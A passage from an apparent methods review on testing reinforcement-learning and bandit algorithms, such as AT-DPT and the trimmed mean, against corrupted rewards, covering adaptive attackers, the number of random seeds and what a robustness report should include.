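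The non-adaptive test may have been too easy, because the first version of AT-DPT lost more to random shifts (39.7) than to trained non-adaptive attackers (29.8). *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says that an attack adapted to a defence should almost always do much better than one that ignores it. A likely reason for the weak attacks is that Sasnauskas and colleagues tested each AT-DPT model with attackers trained against a model from a different run. This kept the model from facing an attack it had already seen, but it also meant that the attacker had not adapted to that model. A stricter test would freeze the finished model and train a new attacker against it.

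Their results for different attack sizes show a similar problem. As the limit rose from 1 to 3 to 5, the regret of Thompson sampling under its own attacker rose from 30.1 to 94.1, then fell to 65.3. Every attack allowed at 3 is also allowed at 5, so the worst-case regret cannot be lower at 5. The attacker at 5 had evidently not found its best strategy after 20 rounds of training. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the attacker's training time and checking that the damage no longer increases.

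The trimmed mean's poor results at 40% corruption are unsurprising. By Agrawal and colleagues' formula, an unrestricted adversary can hide any difference between arms smaller than 0.58 at this noise level, and the best two of five random arms differ by only 0.17 on average. AT-DPT can do better because it has learned which tasks and attacks are likely, but it may lose this advantage in an unfamiliar environment.

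Sasnauskas and colleagues also tested a small grid world in which each false reward differed from the clean one by at most 1. There, ordinary natural policy gradient was nearly as robust as AT-DPT. Under the worst attack, reward per episode fell from 242 to 228 for natural policy gradient, from 267 to 239 for AT-DPT, and from 307 to 144 for DPT. The comparison is not quite equal, because natural policy gradient had 100 practice episodes in each environment.

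### Enough runs

Learners and attackers both depend on chance, so each test needs several random seeds. If a defence collapses in one run out of ten, a test of three runs will miss the problem 73% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse. An average can hide such failures, so the worst runs should be reported separately.

Comparing defences may take even more runs. After ten runs, AT-DPT's regret was 88.1 ± 20.0 and the trimmed mean's was 85.1 ± 23.5 (95% intervals), so the results do not show which was better. Halving those intervals would take about 40 runs. If the tester tries many attacks and keeps the most harmful, its measured damage will partly reflect luck. Repeating that attack on new seeds gives a fairer figure.

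### What to report

A reader needs at least the following to judge a test:

1. **The corruption measure.** The report should say whether the limit applies to steps, episodes or summed magnitude, and who chooses where corruption falls. It should also give the largest corrupted share in any batch or state–action pair. If a penalty replaces a strict limit, as in the in-context study, readers need the sizes the attacker actually used.
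2. **Whether the defence knew ε or C.** Sasnauskas and colleagues trained AT-DPT at the same corrupted fraction they used in the test, and gave the trimmed mean the true fraction. Neither result shows what happens when the designer guesses wrong.
3. **The range of clean and false rewards.** In the five-armed bandits, nearly all clean rewards lay between about −1 and 2. A clip to that range would have been a simple rival to the more complex defences, but it was not among the methods compared.
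4. **How the attacker was tuned.** This includes what it knew about the defence, which model it trained against and for how long, which settings the tester tried, and whether further training increased the damage.
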